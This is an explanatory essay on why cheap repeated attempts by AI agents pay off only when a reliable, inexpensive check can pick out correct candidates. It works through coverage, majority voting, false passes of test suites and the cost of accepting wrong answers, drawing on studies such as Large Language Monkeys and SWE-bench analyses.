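# Why cheap failure is not cheap detection when AI agents generate many candidate solutions

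## The argument and the terms it needs

In generate-and-test, also called guess-and-check, one process produces possible solutions and another selects which to keep. It is one of the oldest methods in computing. For example, a program can find a number's divisors by trying every smaller number and keeping those that divide it without remainder. The guesses don't have to be good, because the division exposes every wrong one.

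AI agents allow the method to be used much more widely. An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps, for instance by reading files, editing a program and running it. Each attempt at a task costs only the computing, so a user can order a hundred attempts where a person would make one or two. The argument is that cheap failure makes up for a low success rate only if there is a reliable and inexpensive way to tell the successes from the failures.

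A *candidate* is one complete attempt at a task by an AI system, such as a program, a proof or a patch (a small change to an existing program, usually to fix a bug). A *check*, or verifier, is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate, such as a person, a second AI system acting as judge, a proof checker (software that confirms every step of a formal proof) or a test suite. A *test suite* is a set of tests that run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The *success rate* is the chance that a single candidate is right. *Selection* is the choice of which candidate to use.

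Some software engineers already work this way. *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code* (2025) collects advice from staff at the AI company Anthropic who use its programming agent, Claude Code. One tip is to treat the agent "like a slot machine" by saving their work, letting the agent run for 30 minutes, and then either accepting the result or starting again, because starting again often works better than repairing the agent's mistakes. The engineers who build Claude Code also set up loops in which it writes code, runs the tests and tries again without supervision. They reserve these loops for prototypes and features at the edge of the product, and watch the agent as it works on changes to the core business logic.

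### The case for cheap failure

The optimistic view is correct where checking is easy. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. The consultant John D. Cook (2024) uses this example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* and applies the lesson to generative AI, whose unreliability he thinks is acceptable if checking a solution is far easier than producing one. Google's AlphaEvolve has found new mathematical results on this principle. The AI researcher Jason Wei describes it in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* as a very clever form of guess-and-check. A typical problem for it is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, and a computer can measure any proposed packing immediately.

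Another argument comes from research, where a few large successes can make up for many failures. Wei, in *AI research is a max-performance domain*, argues that an AI researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed if they produce a seminal work every few years. A comment in a LessWrong thread by George Adams applies this idea to AI systems that do AI research. The commenter holds that most tasks in AI research "don't require much reliability", since many experiments fail anyway and their impact is very uneven.

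Suppose an agent produces 100 candidates for one task at $2 each, and 10 of them are right. The batch costs $200, so each right answer costs $20. If doing the same work by hand would cost several hundred dollars, a 10% success rate looks good enough. The *coverage* of a batch is the chance that at least one candidate in it is right, whether or not anyone can tell which. For a batch like this one, coverage is close to 100%.

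The price of $20 holds only if someone knows which ten are right. Suppose instead that a person has to check the candidates, at $100 of working time each, in random order until one proves right. With one candidate in ten right, that takes about ten checks, or $1,000, though in about a third of such searches the first ten checks find no right answer. Finding all ten right answers would mean checking nearly the whole batch, for over $9,000.

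A small formula covers both situations. Let *a* be the price of an attempt, *c* the price of a check and *p* the success rate. If the user makes and checks candidates one at a time until one is right, the average bill is

(*a* + *c*) / *p*

With free checking this gives $2 / 0.1 = $20. With checks at $100 it gives $1,020, of which the attempts account for only $20. Halving the price of an attempt now saves $10, whereas doubling the success rate to 20% saves $510. The success rate therefore matters much more when every failure takes up somebody's time than when only the attempts cost money. In *The Futzing Fraction*, the programmer Glyph does a similar calculation in hours, with separate terms for writing the prompt, running the model, checking the output, and the time a person would need unaided.

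The formula is generous to the agent. It assumes a check that never errs, and attempts that succeed or fail independently of one another.

### The premises, and where the objections fall

The argument against relying on cheap failure has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attempts are cheap.
2. A right answer has value only once someone, or some check, has identified it.
3. Identifying it costs something and can go wrong.
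4. So the check limits the value of more attempts.

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument about a whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result stays high because human time and experience are limited. People's capacity to verify therefore caps the value that anyone gets from the output. This is a theoretical result that depends on the model's assumptions about the two costs. It fits one observation, that AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds.

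Users who pay for computing may dispute Premise 1. As the computer scientist William Bowman (2026) points out in *Against Vibes*, letting an agent refine or retry its work raises the cost of computing, "sometimes substantially". But this only makes relying on many attempts more expensive. If an attempt costs $50 instead of $2, the average bill in the example rises from $1,020 to $1,500.

A more damaging objection is to premise 2, since a candidate can be useful before anyone has shown that it is right, and even if it is wrong. The unsupervised loops at Anthropic produce solutions that are about 80% complete, which engineers then review and finish. People can learn from a failed experiment, and a rough prototype can help a customer work out what to ask for. The example depends on the distinction between right and wrong candidates, which matters less in such work.

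The argument depends most on premise 3, which is much truer of some tasks than of others. Wei's essay on verification gives several examples. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, and following somebody else's data-processing code takes about as long as writing it. Checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. Preparation can make checking faster. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of test cases does the same for some programs. Where such preparation is possible, it only has to be done once and makes every later candidate easier to check.

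The main reply to the argument is also an attack on premise 3. If people are too slow and expensive to check a hundred candidates, perhaps another AI system can do it. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends a second agent for code review because a reviewer with a fresh context is less biased by the first agent's reasoning. Catalini and his co-authors regard AI checking AI as a tempting shortcut that leads to false confidence, since the two systems may share the same blind spots. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how often the checking system makes the same mistakes as the system it checks, which has to be measured.

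Someone could also accept all three premises but deny that the conclusion matters much, because the limit may be high and may be rising. More capable models produce right answers more often, so each check is more likely to find one, and Bowman allows that these models may also reduce the work that verification takes. This objection matters most for forecasts of what agents will do once both success rates and checks have improved.

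### Three costs

In the example, making an attempt costs $2 and checking it costs $100. The example leaves out a third cost, that of using a wrong answer that passed the check, because its imaginary reviewer never makes mistakes. A *false pass* is a wrong candidate that the check accepts, and a *false rejection* is a correct candidate that it rejects. The *reliability of a pass* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If one in ten accepted patches is wrong, and a wrong patch does $5,000 of damage, the expected loss per accepted patch is $500, which is 250 times the cost of an attempt.

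Skipping the check saves the $100 but leaves the user exposed to the damage. In an interview for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Christian Catalini compares unverified output to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that somebody has to fix later. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports Catalini's example of the 2010 flash crash, when complex automated trading systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time.

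Separating the effort of producing a solution from the effort of checking it also explains why repeated attempts are most tempting where they are least safe. In *Agentics*, Clifford sorts programming tasks by how hard they are to implement and how hard they are to verify. Tasks that are hard to implement but easy to verify are ideal for an agent. When both are hard, a person might need days or weeks, while an agent has some chance of getting it right in an hour, so the user has a strong incentive to keep trying. But a user who hasn't built the program must then verify it, which is equally demanding, without having understood the problem. Clifford co-founded a company that sells AI tools to businesses, though this argument goes against the simplest sales pitch for them. The account rests on experience rather than data.

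For checks by people, the useful measure is the *review share*, the time a person needs to check a candidate divided by the time needed to do the task by hand. In the example, if the task would take $500 of working time by hand, the review share is 20%. In software, much of this checking takes place on *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared code base that a maintainer accepts ("merges") or sends back. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* warns that line-by-line review cannot keep up once agents write most of the changes, so either the queue grows or code ships without enough review.

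### Crashes and silent failures

Some failures are easier to detect than others. When a program crashes, or an agent gives up and returns nothing, the failure is obvious without a reviewer. A *silent failure* is a wrong result that looks like a success. If 50 of the 90 wrong candidates in the example crashed, the reviewer would have 50 left to examine, ten of them right, and would need about five checks to find a right one instead of ten. The batch would still contain the same number of right answers and cost the same.

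In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) measured the difference by running four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source programs. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 returned a patch in all 250 runs, but only 44% of its runs passed the projects' tests. On 19 tasks, all five of its patches failed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro returned a patch in only 70% of its runs, but 50% of its runs passed. Judging the two models only by how often they returned a patch would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

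The wrong patches for a given task also resembled one another far more than unrelated patches do, so the agent had largely repeated the same mistake on each run. For almost every task, either all five runs succeeded or none did. These results undercut the assumption that attempts are independent. An average success rate of 10% over many tasks might mean that the agent solves a tenth of the tasks nearly every time and, on each of the others, repeats one misunderstanding across a hundred attempts.

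Mehta's failures were silent to an observer who counted patches, and the test suite exposed them. Other failures pass the tests too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, had to repair a program that built an operating-system command out of text from outside users, a well-known way for attackers to get in. The agent limited the length of the text, renamed some variables and left the dangerous command where it was. The patch passed because the tests contained only harmless inputs, but a security scanner flagged the flaw and a human reviewer confirmed it. Researchers on program repair call a patch *plausible* if it compiles and passes every available test, and reserve "correct" for a stronger standard. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on the check. A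 stricter check makes some silent failures visible, but it usually takes more resources.

### Time horizons

Forecasts of AI progress often express ability as a *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A horizon of four hours means that the AI succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours. When the AI succeeds, it usually finishes much faster than a person, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that it can work alone for four hours.

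It also doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than that. In an article on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) notes that some tasks are hard to verify and reliability is critical to them, so automating them is worthwhile only at a success rate of 98% or more. In the running example, a user without a practical way to check the candidates would have to take whichever one comes, and the other ninety-nine would not make up for a low success rate.

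## Having a right answer in the batch and picking it out

A user who generates a hundred candidates and uses one can end up with a wrong answer in two ways. The batch may contain no right answer, or the user may fail to pick one that is there. Generating more candidates makes the batch more likely to contain a right answer, but it helps much less with picking it out.

### How coverage grows

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the coverage of the batch is

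1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a success rate of 1%, a single attempt gives 1% coverage, 100 attempts give 63%, and 1,000 attempts give 99.996%. The batch of 1,000 contains ten right answers on average. But a user who picks from it at random is right 1% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

Coverage over a set of real tasks usually rises more slowly than this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because the agent solves half the tasks 2% of the time and can't solve the other half at all. A hundred attempts then cover 43% of the tasks, and no number of attempts covers more than 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper bound on coverage, and that real coverage falls further below this bound the more the tasks vary in difficulty.

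Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how the failure rate falls as a model makes more attempts. On any one task, each further attempt cuts the chance that every attempt has failed by the same factor, which they confirm on records of language models solving mathematics problems. The average over many tasks falls far more slowly, because the tasks that remain unsolved are increasingly those with tiny success rates. For example, if every task had a success rate of 50%, ten attempts would leave about 0.1% of tasks unsolved. If success rates were instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average would still be 50%, but reaching 0.1% would take 999 attempts.

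Repeated mistakes, like those in Mehta's runs, are another reason for slow growth. An agent that misreads a task 95% of the time will mostly repeat the misreading, even if every attempt starts afresh. The formula still works if *p* is the success rate on that task. Bay and Yearick checked this on five sets of runs by a small model and found that the success rate on a given problem barely changed between sets.

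If the agent misreads the task every time, *p* is zero and more attempts won't help. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases blind spots and shows that coverage levels off at the share of cases outside them, however many attempts the same system makes.

### Large Language Monkeys

The best-known measurement of the gap between coverage and selection comes from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. The title refers to the infinite monkey theorem, according to which a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random would eventually produce any given text. They used five sets of problems:

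- GSM8K, word problems in grade-school mathematics
- MATH, harder mathematics problems
- MiniF2F-MATH, formal mathematics problems whose proofs the proof checker Lean can confirm
- CodeContests, competitive programming problems
- SWE-bench Lite, real faults in open-source programs

Two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, made 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite. Coverage rose steadily on all five sets. Some very weak models also gained a lot. Coverage on MATH for the tiny Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. However, no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

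GSM8K and MATH have no automatic check that a user could run on a new problem. The researchers measured coverage with the answer key, then tried three ways of choosing an answer without it. The first, *majority voting*, takes the most common final answer. The second takes the candidate with the highest score from a *reward model*, a model trained to score the quality of answers. The third combines the two by weighting each candidate's vote by its score.

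All three selection methods levelled off at around 100 attempts. For the smaller Llama model on MATH, coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer in the batch, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the biggest improvement from any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly, so the user would still have received a wrong answer more than half the time.

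To test whether many of the right answers were lucky guesses, which no check could have recognised, Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions in which the smaller Llama model had reached the right answer. The reasoning was correct in more than 90% of them, including most of those for problems that the model rarely solved. A better check would therefore have had correct reasoning to detect.

The coding results were much better because tests selected the solutions. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model also beat a single attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o, solving 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, compared with 24% for $39.

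But the tests that picked the winning patches were the same ones the benchmark uses for grading. The 56% therefore measures coverage, and a developer fixing a new bug would reach it only if they already had equally good tests. Even these tests were inconsistent for 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, where the same patch could pass on one run and fail on the next. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 out of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. False rejections like these waste correct answers. The next section covers false passes.

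### Why voting fails when the commonest answer is wrong

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, relies on right answers agreeing and wrong answers differing, so that the right answer can win with a small share of the votes. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 stored answers, eight of them right. A vote among nine answers drawn at random picks the right one 97.8% of the time if the twelve wrong answers are all different, but only 20.5% of the time if they are all the same. In both cases 40% of the stored answers are right, so a user can't tell from the success rate alone whether voting will work.

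Suppose that a model gives the right answer to some problem 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 40% of the time. The remaining 30% of its answers are wrong in ways that never repeat. More attempts then have the following effect:

| Attempts | Coverage | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 11% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | under 0.01% |

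Ten attempts help a little, because the vote discards the scattered answers and the right answer sometimes gets more votes than the common mistake by luck. Luck matters less as the batch grows. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 300 are right and about 400 make the common mistake, so the mistake gets the most votes almost every time.

Bay and Yearick turn this into a general limit, which they call the *modal ceiling* after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. If a model has a single most common answer to each problem, the vote converges to that answer as the number of attempts grows, because by the law of large numbers each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. Over a set of problems, the accuracy of voting therefore approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right, and this share doesn't depend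 on the number of attempts. On a problem where the most common answer is wrong but the model is sometimes right, coverage tends to 100% while the accuracy of the vote tends to zero.

They measured the gap on two sets of published records. In the GSM8K attempts from *Large Language Monkeys*, coverage for the smaller Llama model reached 100%, while voting levelled off at 87%. In the other set, an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 88%, while voting reached 45% by about 64 attempts and then barely changed. The 256 answers to a typical problem were no more varied than random picks from 13 equally likely answers.

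These figures also show that voting helps. A single attempt by the smallest model was right about 27% of the time, and voting added 18 percentage points without any outside check. On more than half of the problems that the vote got right, fewer than half of the model's attempts were correct. The right answer still won on these problems because the wrong attempts were split among different answers.

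Average accuracy can rise even when results get worse on most problems. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions and compared a vote among 64 answers with a single answer. Voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. The level of agreement among the answers didn't show which questions would benefit from voting. Even where the first model's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only about half the time.

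Different models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote among 15 models on a multiple-choice test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though with 15 models and a few options per question, some of that coverage probably comes from lucky guesses.

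Voting is also limited for agents because it needs answers that match. Two correct solutions to an equation end in the same number, but two correct patches may share hardly any code. Reward models avoid this problem by scoring each candidate separately, but they are limited by how well their scores separate right candidates from wrong ones. A perfect scorer would pick a right answer whenever the batch contained one. With an imperfect scorer, a larger batch brings more right candidates but also more wrong ones that happen to score highly.

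### Why coverage alone cannot identify the right answer

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that no rule, however much cleverer than voting, can find a right answer from the batch alone for every kind of task. Their proof uses an artificial task with *M* possible actions (at least two), exactly one of which is wrong. The selector has no information about which one it is, and the generator proposes every action equally often, whichever one is wrong.

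With *M* = 10, the task could be to press a safe button on a panel where nine buttons are safe and one sets off an alarm. A single candidate is right 90% of the time, and a batch of two has 99% coverage. If the selector is given a million more candidates, each button appears about 100,000 times, whichever one sets off the alarm, so the extra candidates contain no information about which button to avoid.

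The proof covers two kinds of selector. One kind compares two candidates and picks the better. Suppose it has to choose between buttons 3 and 7, and one of them is bad. A useful selector must pick the other more than half the time, whichever one is bad. But it gets the same evidence in either case, so it picks 7 equally often in both, and it can't pick each button more than half the time.

The other kind of selector examines one candidate at a time and must never reject a right one. Each button is safe in nine of the ten possible situations, so the selector can't reject it in any of those. The evidence looks the same in the tenth situation, so the selector doesn't reject the button there either, and therefore never rejects anything.

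The proposition is only that such tasks exist, not that most tasks are like this. On many real problems the frequency of an answer is a useful clue, which is why voting helps. In the example, a random choice is right 90% of the time, which isn't bad in absolute terms, but the selector can't do better than this even though coverage is close to 100%. Any improvement requires other information, which could come from running the program, checking the proof or knowing something about the panel.

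That information can help even if it is imperfect. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also show how much a check can contribute if it accepts every right candidate but catches only some of the wrong ones. Suppose it catches one wrong candidate in five. Given one right and one wrong candidate, a selector that uses the check and otherwise picks at random will choose the right one 60% of the time. Repeating the comparison and taking the majority makes the choice more reliable, as long as the errors are independent across repetitions. Tests with fixed inputs normally don't meet this condition, because they will miss the same fault each time. A later section covers whether AI critics come closer to meeting it.

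### Better models leave less to select

None of these results shows that selection will always be the main obstacle. *Large Language Monkeys* used models that are now more than two years old, and several of the later experiments used very small ones. A better model is right more often on a single attempt, which leaves less to gain from selection. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, perfect selection can raise accuracy by at most 1 − *p*, which is 99 percentage points when *p* is 1% and 10 when *p* is 90%.

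The two Llama models on GSM8K show the effect. According to Bay and Yearick, the smaller model was right on 77% of single attempts and the larger one on 93%. Coverage was about 100% for both, but voting fell 13 points short of coverage for the smaller model and three points short for the larger.

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 150 competition questions with 16 answers to each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the batch contained a right answer 87.7% of the time, so perfect selection would have added about nine points. When the vote was wrong, the batch contained a right answer only 43% of the time, so better selection could not have fixed most of the remaining errors. Using a stronger model to correct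 a weaker model's vote had no clear advantage over using the stronger model alone.

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, reached a similar conclusion in a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems and a five-hour limit. With eight attempts per problem and a vote, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved 39.3 problems on average, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31. Giving the smaller model 32 attempts reduced its score to 26, because each attempt had less time. No prompt change reliably helped. The larger model's best run scored 42, while its coverage with 20 attempts was about 45.5 problems, according to the organisers' data. Nitarach attributes the difference to selection, though some of it may come from comparing eight attempts with 20.

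The same thing happens outside mathematics. *ScaleDiag* (2026) examines models that have to find the right point to click on a screen. Repeated attempts often included a correct point that the model's default answer had missed, but choosing the most central of the proposed points changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points in either direction. As correct points became more common among the attempts, the default answer was also more likely to be correct, so repeated attempts had less to add.

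However, better reasoning can make the remaining errors harder to spot. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same models with and without a written chain of reasoning. With reasoning, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, which hurts voting on problems where it depends on wrong answers differing. But the models were also wrong less often, so there were 2.7 times fewer such problems.

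How much the remaining errors matter depends on the task. METR gives the example of work that is worth automating only at a 98% success rate. To meet that threshold, a model that succeeds 90% of the time would need to improve or be paired with a check that catches most of its mistakes.

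## How wrong answers that pass the test limit the value of more attempts

Most checks catch some mistakes and miss others, so a user who keeps whatever passes will sometimes keep a wrong candidate.

### Calculating the reliability of a pass

Three numbers determine the reliability of a pass, which is the share of accepted candidates that are right:

- *p*, the success rate
- *t*, the chance that a right candidate passes
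- *f*, the chance that a wrong candidate passes, or the *false-pass rate*

Of all the candidates, a share *pt* are right and pass, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the reliability of a pass is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the running example, an agent produces 100 candidates and ten of them are right. Suppose a test passes 95% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones. On average, 9.5 of the ten right candidates pass, along with 4.5 of the 90 wrong ones, so a candidate that passes is right about 68% of the time. That is lower than the 95% a user might expect from a test that errs 5% of the time, because wrong candidates outnumber right ones by nine to one.

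If the success rate is 1%, the same test passes an average of 0.95 right candidates and 4.95 wrong ones out of every 100, so only 16% of the candidates that pass are right. *NOVA* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that search for new knowledge. Once a system has made the easy discoveries, new right answers become scarce. If the test still passes the same share of wrong answers, they can come to make up most of the newly accepted results.

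The calculation is simpler in odds. Before the test, the odds that a candidate is right are 1 to 9. Passing the test multiplies them by *t*/*f*, which is 19 here, so they become 19 to 9.

### Retrying until something passes

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) likewise states that, for AI-generated training data, the chance that an accepted sample is wrong depends on the model's ability and the check's defects, not on how many samples the model produces.

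Suppose the user runs the agent until one candidate passes the test. Each attempt has a 9.5% chance of producing a right candidate that passes, a 4.5% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, and an 86% chance of producing one that fails. A failure doesn't change the odds for the next attempt, so the first candidate to pass has a 68% chance of being right, whether it comes on the first attempt or the fiftieth.

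Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a user who makes *N* attempts and picks at random among those that pass. If *s* is the chance that a single candidate passes, the chance of ending up with a right answer is the reliability of a pass multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ. In the running example this gives:

| Attempts | Coverage | User gets a right answer | User gets a wrong answer | Nothing passes |
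|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 68% | 32% | almost 0% |

The first ten attempts help a great deal, because without them the user would usually have nothing. But the user's chance of ending up with a right answer can't rise above 68%, even though the batch almost certainly contains one.

An imperfect test is still useful if a person reviews the candidates that pass. In the running example, the reviewer needed about ten checks, at $100 each, to find a correct candidate. Reviewing only the candidates that pass the test reduces this to about one and a half checks.

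### When a pass is worth accepting

Without a reviewer, the decision depends on how much damage a wrong answer does. Let a right answer gain 1 and a wrong accepted answer cost *c*. If a pass is right with probability *r*, accepting it gains *r* − *c*(1 − *r*) on average. This is positive only when *r* is greater than

*c* / (1 + *c*)

The threshold is 50% when the loss from a wrong answer equals the gain from a right one, 80% when the loss is four times the gain, and 91% when it is ten times the gain. With an 80% threshold, the user in the running example should reject even the candidates that pass, because accepting one would lose, on average, about 0.6 times the value of a right answer.

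In the first section's example of a $500 task, a wrong patch does $5,000 of damage. The threshold is 91%, so patches that are right 90% of the time would lose the user $50 each on average.

By the same formula, a test that passes 95% of right candidates must pass fewer than 2.6% of wrong ones to reach 80% reliability at a 10% success rate. If the success rate is 1%, it must pass fewer than 0.24% of wrong ones.

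### Experiments on simple programming tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured these effects in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using models that are now old. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks with small test suites. Other researchers had already written much larger suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, for the same tasks. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests to check candidates and the larger suites to decide which candidates were correct.

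The models ranged from small open ones, such as Vicuna-7B, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model produced at least 200 candidates per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Cohere's Command Light produced 1,000 on HumanEval+ because it passed the tests so rarely.

One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong candidate also rounded the numbers down to integers, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

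Among answers that passed the tests, the share that were wrong rose almost linearly as models got weaker. The share that are correct limits the accuracy a model can reach by retrying, even with unlimited computing. For some of the weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would let them match it. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks in the analysis, and 128 of the 321 from MBPP+, fewer than 90% of passing answers were correct.

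The researchers then asked how many attempts a user should make if computing is free but accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty. An accepted answer scored 1 if it was right and lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points if it was wrong, and a task scored zero if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. In a theoretical version with a penalty of 10, the best number of attempts for almost every model was zero, so the user shouldn't use the model at all.

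The best number of attempts depends on the model as well as on how much harm a wrong answer does. When wrong answers did little harm, that number was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models than for the others, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference. They also didn't estimate how much harm a wrong answer does in practice.

### Why later attempts are riskier

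Retrying doesn't change the reliability of a pass on a single task, but across a mixture of tasks, later passes are less reliable. The tasks that still have no passing candidate after many attempts are mostly hard, which also slows the growth of coverage. On a hard task, more of the candidates are wrong, so a pass is less likely to be correct. This is why the user should stop after five attempts even though they are free.

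Stroebl and colleagues give figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+ that make it possible to work this out. They count 58% of the tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The test passes every right candidate and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the user stops working on a task as soon as something passes, the later attempts look like this:

| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still open | Reliability of a pass on this attempt |
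|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| Much later | almost 100% | 37% |

With a threshold of 80%, only a pass on the first attempt is worth accepting, while at 50% the user should stop after the second attempt.

Out of 100 such tasks, the first attempt gives a right answer to 56 and a wrong one to 11, and leaves 33 open. Unlimited retries then produce right answers to about 16 of those and wrong answers to about 17. A benchmark that counts only right answers would show an improvement from 56% to about 72%, but wrong answers would also have increased from 11 to about 28.

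*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic grading with grading by hand, and also finds that false passes were more common on harder benchmarks. The automatic scores were too high no matter how many candidates the models produced.

### Evidence from newer models

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a fixed test may miss a larger share of them. Iyengar re-analysed the HumanEval+ data and found that the false-pass rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A plausible reason is that a weak model's wrong programs often fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's tend to fail only in rare cases that a small test suite leaves out.

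This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have less reliable passes. A strong model's wrong answers may pass more often, but it gives so few of them that its passes can still be more reliable. Suppose a weak model is right 5% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass. If every right answer passes, 78% of the weak model's passes are right, compared with 95% of the strong model's.

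Recent coding agents also produce many false passes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, from the 30 best agents on its leaderboard at the end of 2025. They used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the existing tests didn't reach. They then had it write incorrect patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those patches. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the agents' patches, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

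In one task, a program had to pass a password to a database tool as text. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed that would have failed with a numeric password. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes.

Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, and another in which 12.75% of an early agent's patches were wrong but passed. Part of the difference probably comes from how hard each team looked for mistakes. Yu and colleagues may also have rejected some good patches. On 53 of the 500 tasks, their new tests initially required details of the reference fix, and the team had to correct those tests by hand. They still rejected 15% of the patches when they left out those tasks.

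A reliability of 80–85% is much better than 68%, but it is close to the 80% break-even point when a mistake does four times as much harm as a right answer does good. The 80–85% also includes patches that pass the stronger tests but that a project's maintainers might still refuse for other reasons.

These agents submitted one patch per task, so the study doesn't show what happens when they retry. Iyengar looked for public data and found no release with more than about 25 graded runs of one agent on each SWE-bench task. The ceiling is well established in theory and on small programming tasks, but nobody appears to have measured it for a recent agent that makes hundreds of attempts.

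### Better tests and stronger models

One remedy is to improve the test. If the test in the running example passed 0.5% of wrong candidates instead of 5%, the chance that a passing candidate is correct would rise from 68% to 95%. A proof checker is more reliable still, because it accepts almost no wrong proofs.

Yu and colleagues spent only about $5 for each task whose tests they improved, but their method starts from a known correct fix, which a developer with a new bug doesn't have. Harder problems don't automatically come with better tests. Improving the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, lowered the agents' scores by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

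Some tasks already have good tests. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests problems and found that for most problems, no wrong program passed the public tests.

Stronger models also make a pass more reliable. If the success rate in the running example rose from 10% to 50%, 95% of passing answers would be correct with the same test. If the false-pass rate also rose from 5% to 20%, because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot, 83% would be correct. That is still well above the original 68%, but a user who had measured the test only on the old model would overestimate the improvement.

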